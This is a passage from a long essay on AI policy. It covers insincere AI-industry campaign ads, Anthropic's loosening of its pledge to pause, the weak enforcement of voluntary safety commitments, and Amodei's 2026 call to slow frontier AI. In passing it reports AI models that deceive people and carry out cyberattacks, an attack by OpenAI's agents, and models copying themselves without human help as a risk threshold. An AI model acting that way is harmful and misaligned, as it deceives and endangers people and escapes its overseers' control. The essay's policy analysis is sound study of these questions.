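The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave an influential account of why insincere argument wrongs the hearer. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he argued that people who seriously assert something implicitly claim that it is true, that it is appropriate to say, and that they mean it. The hearer may challenge any of these claims. Speakers can defend a statement's truth with evidence, but they can show that they mean it only through their behavior over time.

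Habermas contrasts this kind of speech with strategic action, in which someone tries to get a result out of another person. A threat is strategic but not deceptive, because both people know what the speaker wants. Strategic action is deceptive when it is concealed, meaning that the speaker acts as if he wanted the hearer to judge the reasons but seeks an effect he could not get openly.

If the narrator of the Bores ad had ended by explaining that its sponsors opposed Bores because of his AI law, and that they included a founder of Palantir, many viewers would probably have laughed. The ad depended on viewers not knowing this, so it was what Habermas calls concealed strategic action. The Utah and Texas ads also depended on viewers not knowing about the sponsors. Few people who admired McAdams for opposing MAGA would have been pleased to learn that the same donors were promoting a MAGA warrior.

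A viewer who reads the name "Think Big" or "Jobs and Democracy" on a campaign ad doesn't know that an AI investor or an AI safety donor paid for it. A defender of the ads could answer that nobody expects a campaign ad to be sincere. A defence lawyer likewise argues for acquittal whatever she privately thinks, without deceiving jurors, but the jurors know whom she represents.

Paid influencers make sincerity even harder to judge. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of the industry, quotes a WIRED report that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread warnings about China's progress in AI. The client was Build American AI, a nonprofit funded by Leading the Future. Its backers may well believe the warnings, but an influencer's followers assume she is giving her own opinion, and she may not have had one before she was offered the deal.

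### Rawls and Schwartzman

The political philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that because laws are coercive, citizens owe each other reasons for them that people with different religions and philosophies could accept. He called this the duty of civility, a moral rather than legal duty that applies to fundamental questions of justice. In a later essay, he wrote that it binds candidates and their campaign managers, among others. He also held that we should sincerely believe the reasons we offer are sufficient.

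The duty may not cover these ads, because donors are not candidates and most rules about reporting AI incidents are ordinary legislation. But if AI could kill a great many people, deciding who may build it looks more like a fundamental question. The Bores ad has a problem with sincerity, but its content would pass Rawls's test, because anyone can consider whether a candidate's past work helped an agency they object to.

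Rawls allowed people to argue from premises they don't share, which he called reasoning from conjecture, as long as they are open about not sharing them. A donor who doesn't admire Trump could tell Trump's supporters that Gober is the candidate for them, if he was open about not sharing their admiration. The Texas and Utah ads include no such disclosure.

Critics of Rawls have complained that his theory encourages people to give acceptable reasons while acting on different ones. Micah Schwartzman replied in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011) that public justification properly includes a principle of sincerity. People should offer a public reason only if they believe it justifies what they are advocating, though it need not be what motivates them. Robert Audi had gone further, arguing that religious citizens should have a secular reason strong enough to motivate them by itself.

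Schwartzman's standard is easier to meet, and it helps distinguish between the ads. Suppose a donor gives to Bores because she fears an AI catastrophe, but also believes that his record on workers is a good enough reason to elect him. She can pay for the working-class ad and meet the standard, even though she would never have donated for the workers' sake. Lonsdale could meet it with the Palantir ad only if he thought that Palantir's work for ICE counted against those who did it. We would have to know each donor's beliefs to be sure, and donors to the same committee may disagree.

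One argument for sincerity is that it leads to better decisions. People who argue in public can find each other's mistakes, but only in the reasons they give. If Lonsdale is wrong about the harm done by state laws, debating Bores's employment history won't correct his mistake.

### Elster and the uses of hypocrisy

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, was less worried by insincerity. He studied the assemblies that wrote the American constitution of 1787 and the French constitution of 1791, where delegates often presented their interests as principles. He thought this did some good, and called the effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A delegate who has to argue in public needs a reason that appeals to others, because he can't simply say that a proposal would make him rich. That reason then limits what he can ask for.

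Elster described two of these limits. Listeners become suspicious if the principle fits the speaker's interest too perfectly, so he has to accept a proposal that gives him somewhat less than he wants. He also has to stick to the principle when it no longer suits him, or everyone will see that he never held it.

Suppose an AI company privately wants no regulation at all but can't say so. It argues instead that fifty state laws would be chaotic and that the country needs one good national law. If a senator then introduces a national bill with strict tests, the company can still oppose it, but it has to find fault with particular clauses, and some of its objections may be useful. It may even have to accept a law it didn't want. After Bores's defeat, Leading the Future called publicly for a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Its critics can hold it to that when Congress considers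 one, whether or not it was sincere. They can also hold Brockman to his company's September call for mandatory national rules.

These limits largely don't apply to the campaign ads. An ad about ICE states no principle about AI that anyone could later quote back to Think Big. Dividing the network by party also weakens the pressure to be consistent. Someone who praised and condemned MAGA in the same speech would look ridiculous, but two committees with different names can run opposing ads in different states, and few voters will see both. The Intercept (2026) notes that the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC is divided by party in the same way.

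Elster's argument therefore supports people with a stake in AI arguing about it publicly, even insincerely. It gives much less support to ads that change the subject.

### Wronging voters and getting the policy right

Another, simpler defence of insincere persuasion is that a sound reason is just as good when the person giving it doesn't care about it. If a Manhattan voter thought that building software for ICE should disqualify a candidate, then Bores's years at Palantir were relevant to her decision, no matter who paid for the ad that reminded her of them. She should still have checked whether the ad described his work accurately and whether he had left for the reason he gave.

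This is correct about the reason, but it doesn't excuse the speaker. Even if Leading the Future's donors wronged Manhattan's voters by hiding why they opposed Bores, one national AI law might still be better than fifty state ones. Strong safeguards might also be worth having even if Public First Action's donors wronged voters in Texas. Deciding which network behaved worse does almost nothing to settle whether states should be free to regulate AI.

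Concealment can also distort how people judge a policy by keeping the policy out of the debate. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters support a state AI law, and that its sponsor would win an election 55 to 45. An ad about immigration then turns 10 of his supporters against him, and he loses 45 to 55. Legislators in other states conclude that AI laws are unpopular, although 60 voters still want this one. Even if the ad was accurate and each of the 10 voters had a good reason to switch, the legislators are wrong to treat the result as a verdict on the AI law, which the ad never discussed.

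Politicians are likely to make this mistake because some donors want them to. In Transformer's assessment, Leading the Future meant to make an example of Bores, as the cryptocurrency industry had done with Ohio senator Sherrod Brown by spending more than $40 million to defeat him in 2024. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports Bores's complaint that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. If a state senator drops a bill because she fears an $8 million campaign about her old job, nobody has shown her that the bill is flawed. Money on the other side can likewise scare a legislator with honest doubts about a safety law out of opposing it.

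The damage was smaller in Manhattan than it might have been, because Bores made AI central to his campaign and reporters covered the donors at length. An attentive voter could learn what the fight was about. Other AI issues also reached the public. By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centres, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). But a voter can have firm views about a data centre's electricity use without having heard of the dispute over state safety laws. In most districts where the networks spent money, the candidates had no reason to bring up that dispute.

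Congress could require each ad to name the largest donors behind it. Think Big's ads would then name Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, but Jobs and Democracy's ads would name only Public First Action unless the law also made nonprofits disclose who gave the money they pass to super PACs.

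## Anthropic's pledge to pause and other promises companies have made

Voters can learn from disclosure rules who paid for an ad, but not what the donors will do after the election. A company that wants people to trust it could also give up some of its freedom to act later. Banks lend to people whose character they can't judge because they can take the house if the borrower stops paying. If an AI company would lose more than it could gain by neglecting safety, outsiders could likewise rely on it without knowing why its leaders talk about safety.

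In 2023 Anthropic made a promise that many people understood to mean it would stop making its AI more capable whenever it couldn't do so safely. It dropped the promise in February 2026.

### The wording in 2023 and 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective from 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) divided AI models into safety levels and placed its own model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with having only search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Higher levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse.

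Anthropic planned to test a model every time its effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) grew fourfold, and to check for other improvements every three months. It designed the tests to warn it before a model became dangerous. If a warning came before the next level's protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the warning proved correct, training couldn't resume until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

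Anthropic's board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. The company could also loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version, from October 2024, made this exception much wider. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if any other developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

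Anthropic advertised the promise more prominently than the exceptions. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

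Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced that commitment with a set of plans, reports and conditional promises.

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If protections aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong protections and it has yet to match them |
| Protections for much more capable models | Required of Anthropic | Recommended for the whole industry, but Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
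| Safety goals | Define each level's tests before training models at the level below | Publish a roadmap of goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Public reporting | Test results, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |

Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead. The promise to delay lapses once it no longer believes that it does.

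The 2026 change was the largest, but Anthropic had loosened the policy before. According to its own list of changes, it extended the three-month testing interval to six months in October 2024. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 protections, it decided that they didn't need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It gave a reason each time, and some of the reasons were good. The three-month schedule, for example, had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. By July 2026 it had published four more versions, according to the list of changes in that month's edition.

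### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) explained in an accompanying post that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. The company added protections as a precaution, but it lacked the kind of evidence that would persuade its rivals or a government to do the same.

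Anthropic also blamed politics, saying the federal government had become more interested in economic growth and competitiveness than in AI safety. It doubted that one company could build the protections needed at higher levels. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused and the others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

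Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's arguments, that the old policy distorted the company's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a ruinously expensive pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Any promise has this serious problem if its maker also decides when it applies. The maker can solve it by dropping the promise or by letting someone else make that decision.

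Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He added that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless.

Anthropic didn't literally break the pledge. It says the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen, and it changed the policy through the procedure it had published in 2023. But Williams and Freund, who mostly accept its reasoning, say it gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. Their criticism is fair, because Anthropic had described the pause to a government as the policy's most notable feature.

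Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later warmed to it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it's better to admit this than to retain a promise that nobody will honour. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. An outside reviewer must examine a risk report only if it covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

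The change is consistent with two different motives. Anthropic's leaders may have meant the pledge in 2023 and found by 2026 that keeping it would do more harm than good. Or they may have enjoyed the trust the pledge brought while it was easy to keep. Outsiders again have to guess whether they were sincere, which a binding commitment would have made unnecessary.

### The public benefit corporation and the Trust

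Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and the public benefit stated in its charter. A director who votes for an expensive pause is therefore well protected if shareholders complain.

The law does much less to compel a director who doesn't want to pause. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. Someone injured by an AI model can't sue the directors under this law for neglecting the public benefit. Courts also give directors a lot of discretion in how they balance these interests.

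The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They could replace directors who approved a reckless release. They can't order a pause, and the board only has to consult them before rewriting the policy. Under version 3.0, however, the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on what its competitors are doing. The trustees can therefore veto a report that relies on the justification critics distrust most. But the same 2023 description says that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

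Consumer protection law might also apply. The Federal Trade Commission has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive even when no law required a company to make them. It accused Facebook of this in 2011, and in 2019 Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for violating the resulting order. A safety pledge is harder to enforce this way if the company has always said it might revise the pledge.

### Schelling, Elster and Spence on commitment

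The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why someone might want fewer options. He imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises not to, and may even mean it, but both know he'll have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The victim is better off giving the kidnapper this power over him, because the kidnapper can free him knowing he can expose him if he talks.

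Schelling also noticed that corporations have a legal right to be sued. A company needs this right to borrow money or sign a contract, because otherwise the other side couldn't enforce its promises. Anthropic's pledge to pause gave nobody the right to sue if the company broke it.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster, whose work on hypocrisy applies to public debate, studied promises that people make to themselves. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Elster calls a decision self-binding only if the person changes something in the outside world that will hold him to it when he changes his mind. Anthropic's pledge was not self-binding in this sense, because its board could release itself from it.

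Being unable to change one's mind is useful against temptation but harmful when the facts change. If Ulysses had spotted rocks that the crew had missed, he would have wanted them to obey him. Anthropic's defence is strongest where it learned something new, and in 2023 it probably didn't foresee how ambiguous its tests would be. The defence is weaker on pressure from competitors, which is the temptation that a pledge to pause is supposed to resist. That pressure was also much less of a surprise, because rivals were already racing in 2023 and the emergency clause in the first policy shows that Anthropic had considered what to do about reckless ones.

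In a later book, *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more sceptical about applying the idea to politics, because people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others rather than themselves. A company that asks for a law usually wants to bind both itself and others.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how an act can reveal what someone is like if it is harder for some people than for others. Suppose employers can't tell which applicants are capable, and capable people find it easier to get a degree. Employers can learn something from a degree even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as getting one takes less capable people so much effort that they don't bother. If a degree took everyone the same effort, whether a lot or a little, it wouldn't separate the two groups.

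### When a pledge separates sincere firms from insincere ones

Two hypothetical AI companies, one sincere and one insincere, are deciding whether to pledge to pause if they can't keep their models safe. If the public believes a company, it gains customers, recruits and goodwill from legislators worth 10 units. The sincere company would lose only 6 units by keeping the pledge, because it would do much of the safety work anyway, while the insincere company would lose 15.

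If every firm that pledges is certain to be held to its pledge, the sincere firm gains 4 by pledging and the insincere one loses 5. Only the sincere firm pledges, so the public can trust any firm that does.

If there is only a 20 percent chance that anyone will make a company keep its pledge, the insincere firm's expected cost falls to 3 (20 percent of 15), so it pledges too.

| | Sincere firm | Insincere firm |
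|---|---|---|
| Gain from being believed | 10 | 10 |
| Cost if it is certain to be held to the pledge | 6 | 15 |
| Result of pledging | +4 | −5 |
| Expected cost if the chance is 20 percent | 6, because it keeps its word anyway | 3 |
| Result of pledging | +4 | +7 |

The insincere firm now profits more than the sincere one. Because both kinds of firm make the pledge, the public can't use it to tell them apart. If people realize this and believe a firm only half as much, the benefit of being believed falls to 5. The insincere firm still gains 2 by pledging, but the sincere firm loses 1. Weak enforcement can therefore discourage sincere firms from making pledges.

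The insincere firm stops pledging only when the chance of being held to its pledge is above two in three, since two thirds of 15 is 10. The chance can be that high only if someone outside the firm notices when it breaks its word. If its own managers decide whether it has complied, the chance is close to zero, however solemn the pledge.

Perhaps nobody can force the company to pause, but a regulator can fine it afterwards if it doesn't. To deter the insincere firm from making a false pledge, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must be more than 10. A regulator that inspects better can therefore set a smaller fine. The fine must be above 50 if the chance of being caught is 20 percent, but only above 12.5 if the chance is 80 percent.

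Even the sincere firm may need a penalty to make it keep its pledge, because the cost of pausing can rise. Suppose its rivals speed up and a pause would now cost it 30 instead of 6. It has already benefited from being believed, so it weighs the 30 it would save by breaking the pledge against the expected fine. An expected fine of 12 would have kept the insincere firm from pledging, but it won't make the sincere firm pause. The penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the pledge when the time comes, which may be much larger than the gain from making it.

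None of this works if the company can rewrite its promise. Suppose breaches are always discovered and the fine is 100, but a company that changes its pledge loses only 2 from bad publicity. The insincere firm gains 10 by pledging, then changes the wording just before it would have to pause. It ends up 8 ahead and pays no fine, because it never broke the pledge in force at the time.

### Checks on earlier promises

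Several promises that AI companies have made to governments lack these features. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Another eight companies signed that September, and Apple joined the following year. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the weights from theft and label AI-generated images and sound.

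Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. They used only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two team members scored each of the 480 answers separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were already closer to what they promised.

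The results for protecting model weights were much worse. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure is possible with that many zeros. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government.

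These scores measure disclosure. The companies had promised to publish only some of this information, so one with excellent security could score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. A company could also get credit for a document that didn't match its actions. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The labelling score of 92 percent is inflated because companies that make no images or sound passed automatically.

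OpenAI's high score shows how little can be learned from such documents. In July 2023 it promised to give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that would study how to control superhuman AI. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had given itself four years, so it could say that the deadline hadn't passed. Wang and colleagues still gave it the point for advancing safety research, though not the one for empowering its trust and safety team. Nobody outside the company could have measured how much computing power the team was getting.

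In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February that would set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted only 12 companies with a framework, including Anthropic, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had apparently not published one, which is the easiest part of the pledge to check.

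The promise not to deploy is harder to check because each company sets its own thresholds. Anthropic also signed it, and the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with the promise, but the signatories appointed nobody to rule on such questions. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its promises.

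### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

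An outside auditor would improve on the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticise for providing no way to monitor compliance. But an auditor can tell the public about a breach only if he can publish his findings, and he is more likely to investigate thoroughly if the company can't dismiss him.

The government has also kept another voluntary arrangement secret. Earlier that month, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish his administration's framework for reviewing frontier models, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to the models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The public can't check whether companies have kept to a secret agreement.

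### How well the promises bind

The table compares these promises with two laws and with DuPont's conditional promise to stop making CFCs.

| Promise or law | Can outsiders see a breach? | Can anyone outside enforce it? | Does the penalty exceed the gain? | Is it hard to change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont's promise on CFCs | Partly, since its sales were visible but people disputed the evidence | No | No | No |
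| Tobacco Act of 2009 | Mostly | Yes, the FDA | Often, since the FDA can keep a product off the market | Yes, only Congress can do it |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Rarely | No | No | It is vague enough that companies don't need to |
| OpenAI's 20 percent, 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Partly, but Anthropic ran the tests | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Partly, since the frameworks are public | No | No | No, each company sets its own thresholds |
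| California's SB 53, 2025 | Partly | Yes, the Attorney General | Not for a large company | The law is, but a company can rewrite its framework |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Somewhat better than in 2023, because of the risk reports | No | No | No |
| White House Accord, 2026 | It depends on what the auditor may publish | No | No | No, companies can leave |

SB 53 turns a voluntary practice into a duty, but the penalty is tiny compared with what a leading company could lose by pausing. Anthropic announced in 2026 that investors had valued it at $965 billion. A delay that reduced that value by 1 percent would cost about $9.7 billion, nearly 10,000 times the largest fine for a single violation. Anthropic also keeps the document it uses to comply with such laws separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California probably can't enforce the company's more ambitious goals.

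A bad reputation is also a penalty, perhaps a considerable one for Anthropic. The company presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful developer, and a researcher who feels betrayed can leave for a rival. But investors valued Anthropic very highly in the months after it dropped the pledge, so any damage to its reputation was not large enough to stop its growth.

### What unenforced promises are good for

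Anthropic has evidence that its promises had some effect even though nobody enforced them. It says that the old policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. The companies' practices then helped to shape laws in California and New York. Legislators can more easily require a practice when several companies already follow it and can't claim that it's impossible.

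A company's account of its own influence deserves some skepticism, but the dates support this one, and Williams and Freund also describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for later regulation. Even an insincere company might find it awkward to abandon a practice it had praised in public, as Elster would expect. Anthropic's pledge also gave critics a standard to judge it by. Mowshowitz could quote the old policy against the new one, which he couldn't have done if Anthropic had said only that it took safety seriously.

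The standard's usefulness depends on how commitments are worded. Wang and colleagues blame vague commitments for much of the disagreement between their two scorers, who differed on 117 of 480 answers. If two careful researchers can't agree on whether a company has kept its word, the company can usually find an interpretation under which it has. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what a company must achieve and what evidence would prove it. Anthropic's 2023 pledge was fairly precise by comparison, which is one reason its disappearance caused so much argument. Companies may conclude that vague promises are safer.

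Unenforced promises can also do harm. DuPont's, for example, may have delayed a ban on CFCs. Wang and colleagues warn that a voluntary commitment can create the illusion of action. Norms can also weaken, and Williams and Freund fear that companies that copied Anthropic's policy in 2023 will now copy its retreat without adopting the risk reports.

The promises have probably helped on balance where legislators used them as a first draft of the law, and done more harm where legislators accepted them instead of a law, so their effect depends mostly on legislators. In Seoul, companies agreed not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. A legislature could put that commitment into a bill, have someone outside the company judge whether the risk is below the threshold, and set a penalty large enough to deter violations. Legislators would then learn which signatories still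 supported the commitment as a law.

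## The 2026 call to slow frontier AI

Less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed that companies and governments slow AI development together, which Anthropic had decided it couldn't usefully do alone. On 30 November he published a second part, which outlines a law.

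### What the two essays propose

Amodei gave two reasons for the September essay. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The July attack by OpenAI's agents had also alarmed him.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned almost nothing useful in the extra time. Studying that period's models to make later ones safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

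Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access close to that of an employee, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

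In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned to legislation and proposed five principles for it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

- Companies must assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test and audit the models. The authorities can block a model's training, internal use or release if its risks are unacceptable.
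- Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency can extend the wait.
- The authorities can stop companies from training or deploying models that reach a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

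### Endorsements and stakes

On the day the first essay appeared, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto. Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind the month before to work on broader questions of AI governance, Gabriela Ramos noted in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*.

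These endorsements were vaguer than the headlines suggested. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman's only specific promise was about the evaluators, who can report how fast a company is moving but can't slow it down.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. It listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in the second essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. The shares rose 15.9 percent that day.

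If investors had thought the delay would cost Anthropic much, we would expect its shares to fall, but a single day's trading can't isolate the effect of one announcement. Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had sped this up. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on that news, so some investors who bought Anthropic shares may have been reacting to the same passage.

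The politics had also changed by November. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Philip Morris accepted a law partly because it expected a worse one, and Anthropic may be doing the same. Ramos suspected as early as September that Amodei wanted to prevent government regulation. Amodei has supported regulation since 2023, which suggests that this was not his only motive, but it could still explain why he outlined a law now.

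### Five views of the motive

David Sacks, who now helps lead the president's council of science advisers, responded to the September essay with "go ahead". In his post, which Townhall (2026) reproduces, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most capable models and say their lead is growing. He argued that if their unreleased models frighten them, they can slow down without an antitrust exemption, a new approval process or evaluators to police competitors who are behind. He thought slowing down would be good business anyway, because customers want reliable models and a company whose product enabled a serious cyberattack would face enormous lawsuits. If the companies agreed to slow down only in return for their preferred regulations, he wrote, it would look like blackmail.

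Sacks's argument is stronger than most attacks on Amodei's motives because it gives the companies a way to answer it. He said that slowing down would earn them goodwill, and that refusing would show they were after regulatory capture. But he had also said that slowing down was in their commercial interest, so by his reasoning, slowing down would not show that a company cared about safety.

Dave Karpf's objection doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. Karpf believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic will revise any that get in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

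Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, makes a similar case in *Slippery slop*. Meta began overseeing itself around 2018, and jury trials have since revealed that it was concealing evidence of serious harm to children. She adds that laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection already apply to AI companies, and that officials could enforce them now.

Karpf's objection was a good answer to the September essay, in which the companies would have begun by policing themselves. It applies less well to the second essay, in which Amodei asks for the government to test models and have the power to block them. He also wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Until a law passes, the objection still applies to everything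 Anthropic does voluntarily.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that the heads of AI companies are sincere but want above all to win, so we should watch what they spend on computing. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) also judged, from years of experience with corporate spin, that Anthropic's Amodei and Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

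Anthropic's spending fits Cowen's view. Nathan Calvin, who has also criticised OpenAI, listed conduct that seemed to contradict Anthropic's message, including $500 billion in computing deals and a team to design its own chips. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, such as delaying Anthropic's Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and clashing with the Pentagon. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each.

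Companies also use computing to serve customers and do safety research, and a company that would like everyone to slow down still needs it if it expects its rivals to race. Anthropic's total spending on computing is therefore stronger evidence of what the company will do than of what its leaders fear. A better measure would be the share of its computing used to make the next model more capable, which an embedded evaluator could report.

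Alex Tabarrok, who writes a blog with Cowen, argues in *What regulatory capture actually looks like* that the standard model of capture doesn't fit this case. His view has considerable merit. In Stigler's account, an industry gets favours from the state at the expense of customers who barely notice. Amodei has instead told the public that his industry's products could be catastrophic and asked for officials who could take them off the market, which would be an odd way to seek a quiet favour.

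The journalist Timothy Carney objects to the word "capture" for a different reason. He thinks big business doesn't need to capture the rules because it creates them. If he is right, the lack of a federal AI regulator to capture in the United States is not reassuring, because the companies may be designing one.

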